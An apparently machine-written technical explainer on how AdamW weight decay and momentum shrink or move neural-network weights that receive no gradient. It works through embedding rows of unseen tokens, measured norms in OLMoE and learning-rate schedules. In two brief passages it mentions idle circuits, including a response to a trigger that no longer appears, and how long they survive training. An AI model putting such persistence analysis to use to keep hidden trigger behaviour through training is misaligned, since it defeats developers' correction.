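# How weight decay, optimizer momentum and normalization change neural network weights that receive no gradient

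## What happens to a weight when a batch gives it no gradient?

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers are called weights. A large language model has billions of them. To train the model, a program takes a batch of examples, which for a language model is text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words). It runs the network on the batch and computes the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network predicted each next token. Then it computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Finally, in the optimizer step, it uses a fixed rule to turn the gradient into a small change to each weight. A long training run repeats this cycle hundreds of thousands of times or more.

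Plain gradient descent updates a weight by subtracting its gradient times a small number, the learning rate η, so a weight with zero gradient does not change. A weight is idle when the loss on the current batches does not depend on it, which makes its gradient exactly zero. But hardly anyone trains a large model with plain gradient descent. The long-standing default for language models is AdamW, which does change idle weights.

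### AdamW with the gradient set to zero

AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight. The first moment, m, averages recent gradients and gives the weight momentum, so it keeps moving in its recent direction. The second moment, v, averages the squares of the gradients to track their usual size. The constants β1 and β2 set how far back m and v reach, and λ sets the strength of weight decay, which steadily pulls weights toward zero. The table below gives the update for a weight θ at step t, in the order used in the documentation for PyTorch's *AdamW*. The right-hand column sets the gradient g to zero.

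| Line | With any gradient g | With g = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Decay | θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ | θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ |
| First moment | m ← β1·m + (1 − β1)·g | m ← β1·m |
| Second moment | v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·g² | v ← β2·v |
| Bias correction | m̂ = m/(1 − β1^t), v̂ = v/(1 − β2^t) | the same |
| Step | θ ← θ − η·m̂/(√v̂ + ε) | the same, using the shrunken m and v |

(Bias correction compensates for both averages starting at zero, and hardly matters after the first few thousand steps. Epsilon, ε, is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.)

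Weight decay and leftover momentum can still move the weight. The decay line doesn't contain the gradient g, so it applies at full strength. The last line still uses whatever momentum m remains from earlier batches.

A weight of 0.02, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1 are ordinary values for a language model. With these values, decay multiplies the weight by 0.99997 in one step, a change of 6 × 10⁻⁷. If m̂/√v̂ was 0.1 when the gradient stopped and β1 = 0.9, the leftover momentum moves the weight by about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ on the first step without a gradient, about 45 times as far as decay does. The momentum fades within a few dozen steps, while decay continues for the rest of the run. If the weight has never had a gradient, m and v are both zero, so the momentum term is 0/ε = 0 and only decay changes the weight.

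Decoupling weight decay from Adam's gradient scaling makes a large difference to an idle weight. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proposed AdamW to replace the common practice of adding λθ to the gradient and letting Adam process the sum (L2 regularization). Loshchilov and Hutter objected that Adam divides this sum by the typical gradient size, so weights with large gradients decay too little. An idle weight decays too much. Once its old gradients have faded from v, both of Adam's averages contain only λθ, so the division cancels its size and the weight moves toward zero by up to about η per step, whatever λ is. In the example above, that is 3 × 10⁻⁴ per step, 500 times the AdamW figure. Interpreting a result about unused weights under "Adam with weight decay" therefore requires knowing whether the code used AdamW or L2 regularization.

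Loshchilov and Hutter's published algorithm multiplies λ by a schedule factor but not by the base learning rate, whereas PyTorch multiplies it by the learning rate. With λ = 0.1, weight decay therefore shrinks a weight by 10% per step in the published algorithm (at a schedule factor of 1), but by only 0.003% in PyTorch at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Every λ from here on follows PyTorch's convention.

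### Where the gradient is exactly zero

The clearest case is the input embedding, the table in which a language model looks up a vector for each token it reads. If a token does not occur in the batch, the model never looks up its row, so the row's gradient is exactly zero. Everett and Paquette (2026), in *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions*, ran one pass of a small model, Pythia-70M, over 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens and found that only the rows of tokens in the batch had a nonzero gradient. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries and the batch had 16,384 positions, so at least two thirds of the rows received no gradient on that step.

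Real training batches are far bigger, so only weights tied to very rare or absent features go a long time without a gradient. Everett and Paquette write the chance that a feature appears in a batch as 1 − (1 − p)^B, where p is its frequency and B is the batch size. In batches of four million tokens, a token with a frequency of one in a million is missing from about 2% of batches, and a token a hundred times rarer is missing from 96%.

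The output embedding (or readout) is a second table with one row per token, and its rows get a gradient even when their token is absent from the batch. The model scores each candidate next token by comparing its row with the model's internal vector h, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient on a row is the sum of (p − y) × h over all positions in the batch, where p is the probability given to the token and y is 1 if the token was the right answer and 0 otherwise. For an absent token, p is tiny but positive, so every position pushes the row slightly away from h. In Everett and Paquette's measurement, every readout row had a gradient, and most were small. An absent token's row is nearly idle, meaning that its gradient is not zero but is very small or mostly noise. The difference from a zero gradient matters a good deal, because Adam divides by the typical gradient size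 and can turn a tiny gradient into a sizable update.

Some models use one table for both input and output embeddings ("tied" embeddings), so the output gradient reaches a token's row even when the input gradient does not. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, searched 291 published model repositories for input rows whose norm (length) had shrunk below 10⁻⁶ although the tokenizer could still produce the token. They found such rows in 67 of the 190 models with separate tables and in none of the 101 with tied ones. In a sample of 979 affected tokens, 92% still had output rows of normal size, at least 0.3 times the vocabulary's median. Comparing the input and output rows is a fairly clean natural experiment, because they belong to the same token in the same run and differ mainly in whether they receive a gradient.

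The rows of unused tokens do change in tied tables. *To See the Unseen* (2026) compared the embeddings of 99 unused tokens with those of 100 randomly chosen used tokens in four instruction-tuned models with tied tables and 1 to 27 billion parameters. In every model, the unused rows were more similar to each other than the used rows were, especially where the embedding had the fewest dimensions. This is consistent with the softmax formula, under which the rows of all absent tokens are pushed along the same few directions.

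Mixture-of-experts models also produce gradients of exactly zero. Each layer holds many parallel sub-networks (experts), and a router sends each token to only a few of them. An expert that gets no tokens from the whole batch gets no gradient from the prediction loss. How often this happens depends on the router. Skiadopoulos, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that the number of tokens per expert varies widely and rapidly during training, so an expert may well get no tokens for a while and then get many again. With millions of tokens per batch, the router must choose an expert very rarely for it to get none.

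Weights can also get no gradient when a unit's activation function is flat at zero over part of its input range. The standard example is ReLU, which passes positive inputs through and outputs zero for negative ones. If a ReLU unit's input is negative at every position in the batch, the weights leading into it have zero gradient because the slope is zero, and the weights leading out have zero gradient because they multiply an output of zero. Smoother functions such as GELU and SiLU, now more common in language models, approach zero for large negative inputs without becoming flat, so the weights around an inactive unit get a gradient that is nearly zero. In most of the interior of an ordinary transformer, almost every weight likewise gets at least a small gradient. A gradient of exactly zero is a limiting case there, useful mainly because its arithmetic is simple.

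Liu and colleagues also found that gradient clipping can accidentally set the gradient of every weight in a model to zero. Before each optimizer step, training code usually computes the length of the whole gradient and, if it exceeds a limit, scales the gradient down. Common implementations compute this length by summing squares in 32-bit arithmetic, so a single gradient entry above 1.84 × 10¹⁹ makes the sum overflow to infinity. Dividing the limit by infinity gives a scaling factor of exactly zero, which erases the gradient without an error message. This happened on about 20% of steps when they continued pretraining Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text. On those steps, AdamW still updated the body of the model, using only momentum from earlier steps and weight decay.

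### A gradient of zero and no gradient at all

When a tensor (a block of weights stored together, such as one matrix) receives no gradient, PyTorch records its gradient either as zeros or as None, which means that no gradient exists. According to PyTorch's documentation for *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, the function that clears old gradients between steps, optimizers take the step with a gradient of 0 if the gradient is zeros and skip the step for that tensor if it is None. Momentum and weight decay therefore still apply to a tensor with zeros, while a tensor with None stays fixed. Older releases cleared gradients to zeros by default, and current ones clear them to None.

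In the PyTorch forum thread *Parameters with requires_grad = False are updated during training*, Doyup describes switching off the gradient of a network's first layer partway through a run and finding that its weights kept changing. The gradient was zero just before the optimizer step, and the optimizer was using momentum. In another thread, *Trying to understand Optimizer and relation to requires_grad*, a user asked whether optimizers could check whether a weight's gradient was switched off, and was told that this would break too much existing code.

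Layers like Doyup's are meant to be frozen, which is different from being idle. A frozen weight keeps its value whatever the data contain, because the person running the training has excluded it from the update. An idle weight can still change, but the current data gives it no gradient.

Most idle weights get a gradient of zero rather than None, because None applies to a whole tensor. The input embedding is one tensor, so a batch that uses any row gives the whole table a gradient, with zeros in the rows of absent tokens, and AdamW processes every row. Likewise, when one ReLU unit among thousands in a layer is silent, its weights get zeros and AdamW still processes them. None can arise only when an entire tensor takes no part in the computation, such as when an expert has its own tensors and the code does not run that expert.

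*In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (Benki, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which weights changed despite receiving no gradient. The team added 32,000 tokens for Indian languages to an existing model and set the gradients of the old embedding rows to zero so that only the new rows would train. The old rows still drifted by about 4% over 8,000 iterations, which the team traced to weight decay. (This drift implies an average ηλ of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per step, which is what a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a λ of 0.1 would give.) The training loss looked normal while scores on English tests fell to near-random. The team fixed the problem by saving the old rows before each step, restoring them afterwards, and verifying that every bit matched.

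It is less clear that the drift caused the collapse in English. A uniform 4% shrinkage is a mild change, and English performance recovered only partly when the model trained on Indian-language text alone. It returned to parity in a later run that included 10% English text. Benki and colleagues describe these runs as a debugging sequence, not a controlled comparison.

When a batch doesn't use a whole tensor in a very large run, the training framework determines how the missing gradient is handled, and two of the main frameworks turn it into zeros. Megatron-Core, NVIDIA's library for training large transformers, keeps gradients in long contiguous buffers, and NVIDIA's *core.distributed.distributed_data_parallel* page says that the program must zero all of them at the start of each iteration. The optimizer then reads its gradients from those buffers, so an unused tensor has a gradient of zeros.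 In DeepSpeed, a library that Microsoft developed, a function in the source code creates a block of zeros of the right shape for a parameter that has no gradient. PyTorch's own wrapper for multi-GPU training instead preserves None gradients, and a comment in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.parallel.distributed* explains a setting that keeps them from turning into zeros. On balance, it is safer to assume that an unused tensor in a large language model gets a zero gradient and the full update, though a particular lab's code could differ.

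Some optimizers do not update rows that receive no gradient. PyTorch's *SparseAdam* updates the running averages and the weights only where the gradient has entries, and it has no weight-decay setting, so the row of a token absent from the batch keeps its exact value. It works only with layers that produce gradients in a special sparse format, mainly embeddings. LazyAdam, from an add-on library for TensorFlow, also updates its running averages only for rows that appear in the batch. According to TensorFlow's documentation, this differs slightly from the Adam algorithm and may give different results. The add-on library is no longer developed, but NVIDIA Merlin, a toolkit for recommender systems, includes a version of LazyAdam. By contrast, the ordinary Keras *Adam* does apply momentum to embedding rows that the forward pass did not use, according to its documentation.

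Even with plain AdamW, whoever writes the training recipe chooses which tensors decay. Liu and colleagues describe the standard practice as decaying all two-dimensional matrices, which include the embeddings and nearly all of a transformer's weights. The OLMo 2 developers, however, exempted the embeddings. In such a model, neither weight decay nor momentum changes an absent token's input row, which has no momentum to begin with.

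People usually care about idle circuits rather than single rows or units. An idle circuit is a group of weights that together compute something not needed for the current training data, such as a skill, a memorized fact or a response to a trigger that no longer appears. The lack of a gradient doesn't guarantee that such a circuit survives, because weight decay under AdamW shrinks weights without needing a gradient. To argue that the circuit fades, we need to know how fast, and whether its weights are really idle or also serve some computation still needed for the data.

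## How fast does weight decay shrink an idle weight?

Once its leftover momentum has gone, an idle weight under AdamW changes in only one way: each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. After T steps its value is

θ_T = θ₀ × (1 − η₁λ) × (1 − η₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

The learning rate has a subscript because training code changes it from step to step. Each factor is very close to 1, and for a small number x, ln(1 − x) is almost exactly −x. Taking logarithms therefore turns the product into a sum:

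θ_T ≈ θ₀ × e^(−S), where S = η₁λ + η₂λ + … + η_Tλ

S is the cumulative decay, which determines how much of an idle weight is left. About 90% of the weight remains when S is 0.1, about 10% when S is 2.3, and about a millionth when S is 14. The approximation ignores terms of size x²/2, which add up to less than 0.0005 over a million steps at ηλ = 3 × 10⁻⁵.

The weight halves whenever S grows by ln 2, or about 0.693. At a constant learning rate, this takes ln 2/(ηλ) steps. With η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, the half-life is about 23,100 steps, or 92 billion tokens at four million tokens per batch. A run of a million steps at that learning rate contains about 43 half-lives.

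Large and small idle weights shrink by the same proportion, so a row of idle weights keeps its direction while its length falls. The formula assumes that weights are stored precisely enough to record a change of three parts in 100,000. The common 16-bit formats are too coarse for this, but optimizers usually update 32-bit master weights (a higher-precision copy of the weights that the network computes with), which have enough precision.

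### Weights as a moving average of past updates

Weights in regular use decay at exactly the same rate as idle ones. They keep their size because new updates replace what decay removes. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, made this precise by rewriting the AdamW step as

θ_t = (1 − ηλ) × θ_{t−1} + ηλ × q_t, where q_t = −(1/λ) × m̂_t/(√v̂_t + ε)

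This is the standard form of an exponential moving average: keep most of the old average and mix in a small share of the newest entry. So an AdamW weight is a running average of its own past updates, scaled up by 1/λ. An update made k steps ago counts in proportion to e^(−k/τ), where the timescale τ is 1/(ηλ). At η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, τ is about 33,000 steps. (The half-life is the same quantity times ln 2.)

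Once a weight is idle and its momentum has run out, every new entry in the average is zero, so the old entries fade with nothing to replace them. Old entries fade at the same rate in every decayed weight, whether or not it is in use. Those from 200,000 steps ago have almost disappeared, so the network retains what it learned then only if later batches kept reinforcing it.

The formula also gives the size of the gradient-driven update needed to stop a weight from shrinking. For a weight to stay at 0.02 with λ = 0.1, the ratio m̂/√v̂ has to average 0.002 in the direction away from zero. That ratio is close to 1 when a weight's gradients all point the same way, so even small gradients can stop the shrinking if they consistently move the weight away from zero. A nearly idle weight may therefore not shrink the way an idle one does.

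Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, extended the moving average to learning rates that change. The share of update i in the weight at step t is then η_iλ multiplied by all the later factors (1 − η_jλ). They point out that this share depends on the whole remaining schedule, not just on the value of ηλ at one moment. The share that belongs to the random starting weights is the product of all the factors, which is the e^(−S) above. They want this number to be small, since it measures how much of the random start a trained network still contains. For an idle weight, it is the fraction of the weight's original value that remains.

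Bergsma and colleagues caution that the averaging picture ignores how the updates depend on the current weights. This caveat does not apply to an idle weight, which has no updates.

### The decayed rows of OLMoE-1B-7B

OLMoE-1B-7B, an open mixture-of-experts model, is well suited to testing the formula because its developers published its training data and settings. Its input and output embedding tables are separate, so the input row of a token that never occurs in the training data should be idle for the entire run.

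Liu and colleagues streamed 364 million tokens of the training data, drawn uniformly across its seven subsets, and compared the tokens they found with the norms of the input rows in the released model. Every token in the sample had an input row with a norm between 0.11 and 0.60. The other 251 rows had norms below 10⁻⁶, and 250 of those were between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹².

The settings in *OLMoE* (2024) are enough to predict those norms. Each batch held 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so the main run of 5,033 billion tokens took 1.2 million steps. After a short warmup, the learning rate followed a cosine curve from 4 × 10⁻⁴ down to a tenth of that, averaging 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. With λ = 0.1, S is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ × 1.2 million, or 26.4. A final phase of 100 billion tokens, during which the learning rate fell linearly to zero, adds about 0.05. Each row began as 2,048 random numbers with a standard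 deviation of 0.02, so its starting norm was about 0.9. The predicted final norm is therefore about 3.0 × 10⁻¹².

The measured average is 3.36 × 10⁻¹², which corresponds to an S of 26.3. After more than a million steps and a shrinkage of over eleven orders of magnitude, the predicted exponent is off by about half a percent. Liu and colleagues put the expected value at 26 to 27 and call the match consistent in order of magnitude, but it is closer than that. The fit is close enough to help resolve a discrepancy in *OLMoE*, where the main text starts the final phase at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ but the table of settings gives a peak of 4 × 10⁻⁴ for the whole run. Starting at 5 × 10⁻⁴ would add 0.6 to S and leave the rows at about half their measured size.

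The sample covers less than 0.01% of the tokens in the run, so a token missing from it could still have occurred thousands of times in training. The narrowness of the cluster mostly rules this out. When a weight's running gradient averages are zero, AdamW takes a sizable step however small the new gradient is, so a single appearance would have raised a row's norm to between 0.01 and 0.1. If that appearance came after the first few percent of the run, it would have put the row far outside the cluster. The norms of the 250 rows vary by 1.59%, and their random starting values alone would produce 1.56%, so training seems only to have shrunk the rows by a common factor.

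The one outlier has a norm of 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. By a rough estimate, a row would end up near that size if its token last appeared about a third of the way through the run.

Liu and colleagues also ran a controlled version, training four small models for 3,000 steps with η = 3 × 10⁻³, λ = 0.1 and 500 vocabulary entries that never occurred in the data. In the model with separate tables and decay on the embeddings, the input rows of those 500 tokens shrank to about 41% of their original size, matching (1 − ηλ)^3000 to five significant digits. Sharing one table, or switching off decay for the embeddings, kept the rows at normal size.

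This evidence is strong for weights with a gradient of exactly zero, but much weaker for weights inside a transformer, where almost every weight gets some gradient.

### How common the decayed rows are

In the survey of 291 published repositories described earlier, near-zero input rows appeared only in models with separate tables. Liu and colleagues also split the models by architecture. "Gated" models here are those that replace some or all of their attention layers with recurrent layers such as Mamba.

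| Embedding tables | Architecture | Repositories | With near-zero rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared (tied) | Transformer | 80 | 0 |
| Shared (tied) | Gated or hybrid | 21 | 0 |
| Separate (untied) | Transformer | 152 | 47 (31%) |
| Separate (untied) | Gated or hybrid | 38 | 20 (53%) |

The decay formula doesn't depend on the architecture, so the gap between the last two rows probably reflects which model families are in the sample. The Falcon-H1 and Nemotron families account for 15 of the 20 affected gated repositories. Fine-tuned models also inherit the affected weights from their base models, so the 67 affected repositories represent far fewer than 67 independent training runs.

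However, the survey's cutoff of 10⁻⁶ is strict. A row that starts with a norm near 1 needs an S of about 14 to fall below it, so the survey would miss a run with an S of 10 even though its idle rows had shrunk to 0.005% of their original size. In some runs, rows shrink far below the cutoff. Rows in NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B have norms of 6.6 × 10⁻³⁶, which implies an S of about 81 if they also started near 1.

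The affected tokens include Telugu and Basque word fragments, bits of code with Windows-style line endings, and chat markers that the developers reserved but did not use in pretraining. Fine-tuning brings some of these tokens back into use, and the normalization layers must then normalize an input that is almost exactly zero.

People studied these rows to find "glitch tokens" before anyone used them to check the arithmetic. These tokens, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", made language models behave strangely, apparently because they were in the vocabulary but hardly ever in the training data. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) wanted to find them automatically. They reasoned that in a model with separate input and output tables, the input rows of untrained tokens should shrink toward zero, or stay at their initial values if the recipe doesn't decay embeddings. A small norm should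 identify them in both cases.

They checked this on OLMo v1.7 7B, whose training data is public, and found that a row's norm tracked, across the whole range of frequencies, how often its token had occurred. They also prompted models to repeat each suspect token and counted it as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1%. This confirmed 556 of the 2,540 tokens they tested for Llama 3 8B. A token can go unconfirmed for other reasons, including that its row shrank only partway, so the method detects rare tokens more than it measures decay.

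### Why it matters when a weight goes idle

The unseen tokens of OLMoE were idle from the first step, but a circuit that encodes a skill or a response to some trigger can go idle only after it has formed, partway through training. How much it then shrinks depends on the part of S that is still to come. If the learning rate is falling, that part is smaller than the number of remaining steps would suggest.

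In the main phase of OLMoE's training, the peak rate times λ times the number of steps is about 48. For a weight that goes idle after a fraction x of that phase, integrating the cosine curve gives the remaining cumulative decay:

S(x) ≈ 48 × [0.55 × (1 − x) − 0.45 × sin(πx)/π]

The first half of the run accounts for about 20 of the total 26.4, and the second half for the other 6.3. An idle weight's half-life is 17,300 steps at the peak learning rate and ten times as long at the end of the cosine schedule.

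The next table compares this schedule with two others. Bergsma and colleagues describe a cosine down to a tenth of the peak as the predominant choice for language models, but argue from experiments on hundreds of models that a straight line down to zero gives a lower loss. The third column applies their line to a run with OLMoE's peak rate and length. The last column uses the settings of a much larger recent model from *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026): 25 trillion tokens in batches of 25 million, a λ of 0.1, and a learning rate that stays at 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ until the last fifth of the run. (The calculation takes the paper's "minus-sqrt" decay in its usual sense, in which the rate falls as one minus the square root of the elapsed fraction, and it assumes that the weight in question is one that the recipe decays.)

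| Weight goes idle | OLMoE (cosine to a tenth) | Same run, straight line to zero | Nemotron 3 Super (plateau, then drop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| After 25% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| After 50% | 0.17% | 0.25% | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| After 75% | 17% | 22% | 0.5% |
| After 90% | 57% | 79% | 52% |

Each entry is the fraction of its size that the weight still has at the end of training. In all of these runs, a weight that goes idle in the first half of training shrinks to effectively zero, while one that goes idle in the last tenth keeps at least half its size. In between, the result depends heavily on the schedule. A weight that goes idle at the halfway point ends up more than 20,000 times smaller with the long plateau than with the cosine.

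When a circuit's weights shrink to 17% or 57% of their original size, its function can shrink by more or less than that, because a computation that passes through several layers can fade faster or slower than its weights do. Fine-tuning after pretraining usually adds very little further decay, since the learning rates are lower and the runs shorter. In the Nemotron tokenizer expansion described earlier, 8,000 iterations added only about 0.04 to S.

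S also depends on the number of training steps, not the number of tokens. Nemotron 3 Super trained on five times as much text as OLMoE in slightly fewer steps, because its batches were six times as large. *OLMoE* lists the settings of an older model, OLMo-1B, which trained on two fifths as much text as OLMoE, with the same peak learning rate and batches half the size. Its S works out to about 21, only a fifth lower than OLMoE's.

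S arguably shouldn't grow with the length of the run. Wang and Aitchison trained image classifiers and a 124-million-parameter language model on datasets of different sizes, and found that the best λ falls as the dataset grows, while the best timescale τ, measured in passes through the data, stays roughly constant. At a constant learning rate, S is the length of the run divided by τ, so a developer who kept τ at the same number of passes would get about the same S in a long run as in a short one, provided both runs made the same number of passes. Loshchilov and Hutter had already reported in 2017 that longer runs do better with less decay.

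Labs training large language models mostly haven't followed this. Bergsma and colleagues describe 0.1 as the typical value of λ, and both Nemotron 3 Super and OLMoE were trained with it. As long as λ stays at 0.1, longer training at a similar learning rate and batch size shrinks idle weights more. But labs could easily drop this convention, so it would be risky to assume that an S of 26 or 39 applies to large models in general.

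### Adam with an L2 penalty

With Adam, an idle weight shrinks exponentially only if weight decay is decoupled from the gradient, as in AdamW. Under Adam with L2 regularization, as described earlier, the weight moves toward zero by about η per step once its older gradients have faded. At η = 3 × 10⁻⁴, a weight of 0.02 therefore reaches zero in 0.02/0.0003 ≈ 67 steps, or roughly 70 allowing for some lag in the moving averages. AdamW takes 23,100 steps to halve the same weight. With L2, the weight falls linearly, overshoots zero slightly and then hovers around it.

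Old gradients can take longer to fade from the second moment v than the weight then takes to collapse. If a weight's past gradients were a hundred times larger than the penalty term λθ, its rapid collapse would start only after √v had fallen roughly a hundredfold. Because v shrinks by a factor of β2 per step, that takes about 180 steps at β2 = 0.95, the value in both the OLMoE and Nemotron recipes, and about 9,200 steps at β2 = 0.999, the default in Loshchilov and Hutter's algorithm. Even the longer delay is well short of one AdamW half-life.

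This speed comes from Adam's normalization, not the penalty. Plain gradient descent doesn't divide λθ by its own size. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that an L2 penalty in plain gradient descent produces exactly the same steps as multiplicative decay if λ is converted suitably, so an idle weight shrinks exponentially under both.

### Exempt weights and newer decay rules

If the training recipe exempts a weight from decay, S is zero, and the weight stays where its last momentum left it. The usual practice of decaying only two-dimensional matrices exempts biases (constants that a layer adds to its output) and the gains of normalization layers (learned factors that rescale each channel). Wang and Aitchison left normalization layers undecayed in all their experiments. Biases and gains make up a tiny share of a transformer's weights, and OLMoE has no biases. In models with biases, an idle unit can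 keep its bias at full size while the weights around it shrink, which may change when the unit switches on and how strongly.

Embeddings are the most important exemption from weight decay, because they contain the clearest cases of idle weights. Liu and colleagues trace OLMo 2's choice to exempt them to earlier work by Takase and colleagues, who found that very small embeddings raise the gradients in a transformer's first layers. None of the OLMo 2 or Olmo 3 models in the survey has a near-zero row for a token that its tokenizer can produce, even though their embedding tables are separate. Some recipes drop decay altogether, and *OLMoE* lists one, OpenMoE, which used the Adafactor optimizer with λ set to zero.

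*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) reports that developers have increasingly replaced AdamW with Muon since 2025. Muon updates a weight matrix as a whole, adjusting its momentum so that the step has about the same strength in every direction the momentum covers. It uses AdamW's decoupled decay, with the same factor 1 − ηλ, so the formula for S still applies. But Muon mixes information across rows and columns, so a single idle entry can still get an update when other entries in its matrix receive gradients. A row or column with zero momentum in every entry gets no such update and only decays.

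In *Cautious Weight Decay*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) propose decaying a weight only when decay doesn't work against the optimizer's own update. If the optimizer subtracts u from the weight θ, their rule applies decay when u × θ ≥ 0, meaning that the update pulls the weight toward zero or leaves it unchanged. They report lower final losses than with standard decay on language models with 338 million to 2 billion parameters.

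A "cautious" rule decays a weight θ only when its update u satisfies u × θ ≥ 0. Idle weights still decay at full strength under this rule, because their u × θ is exactly zero. An implementation that tested for u × θ > 0 would never decay idle weights, and the difference would probably not show up in the loss. For a nearly idle weight whose updates are pure noise, the condition should hold about half the time, which would double the half-life.

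Chen and colleagues also show theoretically that when the loss has a flat region of equally good solutions, their rule keeps moving through it toward smaller weights, whereas Adam without decay stops. The axis of an idle weight is one such flat direction.

Apte proposes multiplying the usual decay by η/η_max, the current learning rate as a fraction of its peak. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1 − λη²/η_max, whatever the update is. Apte credits Defazio with introducing the same rule earlier for a different reason. The rule equals standard decay at the peak learning rate, but when the rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak, decay falls to a hundredth of its peak strength instead of a tenth. Apte trained mixture-of-experts models of up to 932 million parameters with Muon and found that the scaled rule reached the same loss in up to 30% fewer steps.

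If large labs adopt the scaled rule, weights that go idle late will last much longer. On OLMoE's schedule, the rule would lower the total S only from 26.4 to about 19, which is still enough to erase a weight that is idle from the start. But a weight that went idle halfway through training would keep 12% of its size instead of 0.17%, and one that went idle 90% of the way through would keep 94% instead of 57%.

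## How far does momentum carry a weight after its gradient stops?

Stored momentum keeps moving a weight after its gradient stops. This coasting is much faster than weight decay at first, but it soon ends. The total distance depends on how quickly the momentum fades, which differs between optimizers.

### Coasting under SGD with momentum

SGD (stochastic gradient descent) with momentum keeps a first moment but no second moment:

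m ← βm + (1 − β)g, then θ ← θ − ηm

With g = 0, every step multiplies m by β. The weight moves by ηβm, then by ηβ²m, and so on, which is a geometric series:

total coasting = ηm × β/(1 − β)

At β = 0.9 this is 9ηm. If the gradient had been steady before it stopped, m equals g, and the weight coasts as far as nine more ordinary steps would have taken it. (PyTorch's SGD leaves out the factor 1 − β by default, so the same η has a larger effect there.)

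A single gradient g adds (1 − β)g to m, and its effects on that step and all later ones add up to ηg, the distance plain gradient descent would have moved the weight in one step. Momentum spreads the effect of each gradient over time without changing the total, so the distance a weight coasts after its gradients stop is the part of their effect that has not yet been applied.

Everett and Paquette analyzed how momentum affects weights that get a gradient only occasionally. In their simpler model, which represents an embedding table, each training example contains a given feature with probability p, and the weights for that feature are trained by least squares. When a batch doesn't contain the feature, its momentum is multiplied by β and its weights keep moving in the direction of old gradients. If the feature is rare and β is small, the momentum dies out before the feature returns, so successive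 gradients never build on each other. A β large enough for the momentum to last that long also makes the weights drift for longer on outdated gradients.

The effect of momentum depends on how long it retains a gradient compared with how long learning takes. Momentum retains a gradient for about 1/(1 − β) steps, however rare the feature is. Gradient descent needs about 1/(ηp) steps to reduce the error by a constant factor, so learning is slower for rarer features. When learning takes much longer than retention, the average error follows the same curve as under plain SGD with the same learning rate. When the two times are similar, momentum can reduce the error up to twice as fast for the same final noise level. When learning takes less time than retention, the weights overshoot and oscillate.

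Rare features usually belong to the first case. In one of Everett and Paquette's simulated vocabularies, the best settings at a batch size of 65,536 were η = 279 and β = 0.79. SGD can use learning rates this large because nothing rescales its small gradients. With these settings, learning a token with a frequency of one in 100,000 takes about 360 steps, while retention lasts about 5. Their exact formula for the error doesn't include the lengths of the gaps between active batches, so drift during the gaps does no separate damage on average. Their theory doesn't cover Adam, which treats rare gradients very differently.

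### Coasting under Adam

Adam divides m by √v, and both fade when the gradient is zero. After k steps, m has shrunk by a factor of β1^k and √v by a factor of (√β2)^k. The ratio m/√v, which sets the size of the step, has therefore changed by a factor of r^k, where r = β1/√β2. Adding up the steps gives

total coasting = η × (m/√v) × r/(1 − r)

where m/√v is the ratio at the moment the gradient stops. The formula assumes a constant learning rate and ignores ε, which can only shorten the coasting, since it stops the denominator from shrinking as fast.

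For β = (0.9, 0.95), the usual choice for pretraining language models, r is 0.923 and r/(1 − r) is about 12. For β = (0.9, 0.999), the original default, r is 0.900 and r/(1 − r) is about 9. If the gradients were steady and all in one direction before they stopped, m/√v = 1. At η = 3 × 10⁻⁴, a weight with that ratio moves another 0.0036 under the first setting, which is 18% of a weight of 0.02. With the more ordinary ratio of 0.1 from the earlier example, it moves 1.8% of its size. In both cases, 99% of the movement happens within 58 steps.

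The series has a finite sum only if r is below 1, so β1 must be less than √β2. If β1 is greater than √β2, the denominator shrinks faster than the numerator, and the steps get larger after the gradient stops. With β1 = 0.99 and β2 = 0.95, for example, m/√v would grow by 1.6% per step and double every 44 steps. Only ε would end the growth. If √v started at 10⁻⁵ and ε was 10⁻⁸, the ratio would rise from 1 to about 34 before falling.

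Equal values of β1 and β2 are safe, because a number between 0 and 1 is always smaller than its square root. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) studies a schedule that keeps the two equal while raising them toward 1 during training. In a simplified model where nonzero gradients arrive at random, it proves a bound on the average size of Adam's updates that holds however rare those gradients are. But coasting gets longer as the two values rise. With both at 0.95, a weight with m/√v = 1 coasts 38η instead of 12η.

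### One gradient after a long idle spell

So far the weight had regular gradients until they stopped. Now suppose that it has been idle for so long that m and v have both faded to almost nothing, and a single batch gives it a gradient g. Then m = (1 − β1)g and v = (1 − β2)g². In the ratio m/√v, the size of g cancels, and only its sign is left:

m/√v = ±(1 − β1)/√(1 − β2)

The first step is therefore 0.45η for β2 = 0.95 and 3.2η for β2 = 0.999. The total distance, including the steps after the gradient stops, is 1/(1 − r) times as long, or 5.8η and 32η respectively. At least nine tenths of it comes after the gradient stops. At η = 3 × 10⁻⁴, a weight of 0.02 moves by about 9% of its size in the first case and 48% in the second. These figures don't depend on the size of the gradient, as long as it was well above the level where ε matters.

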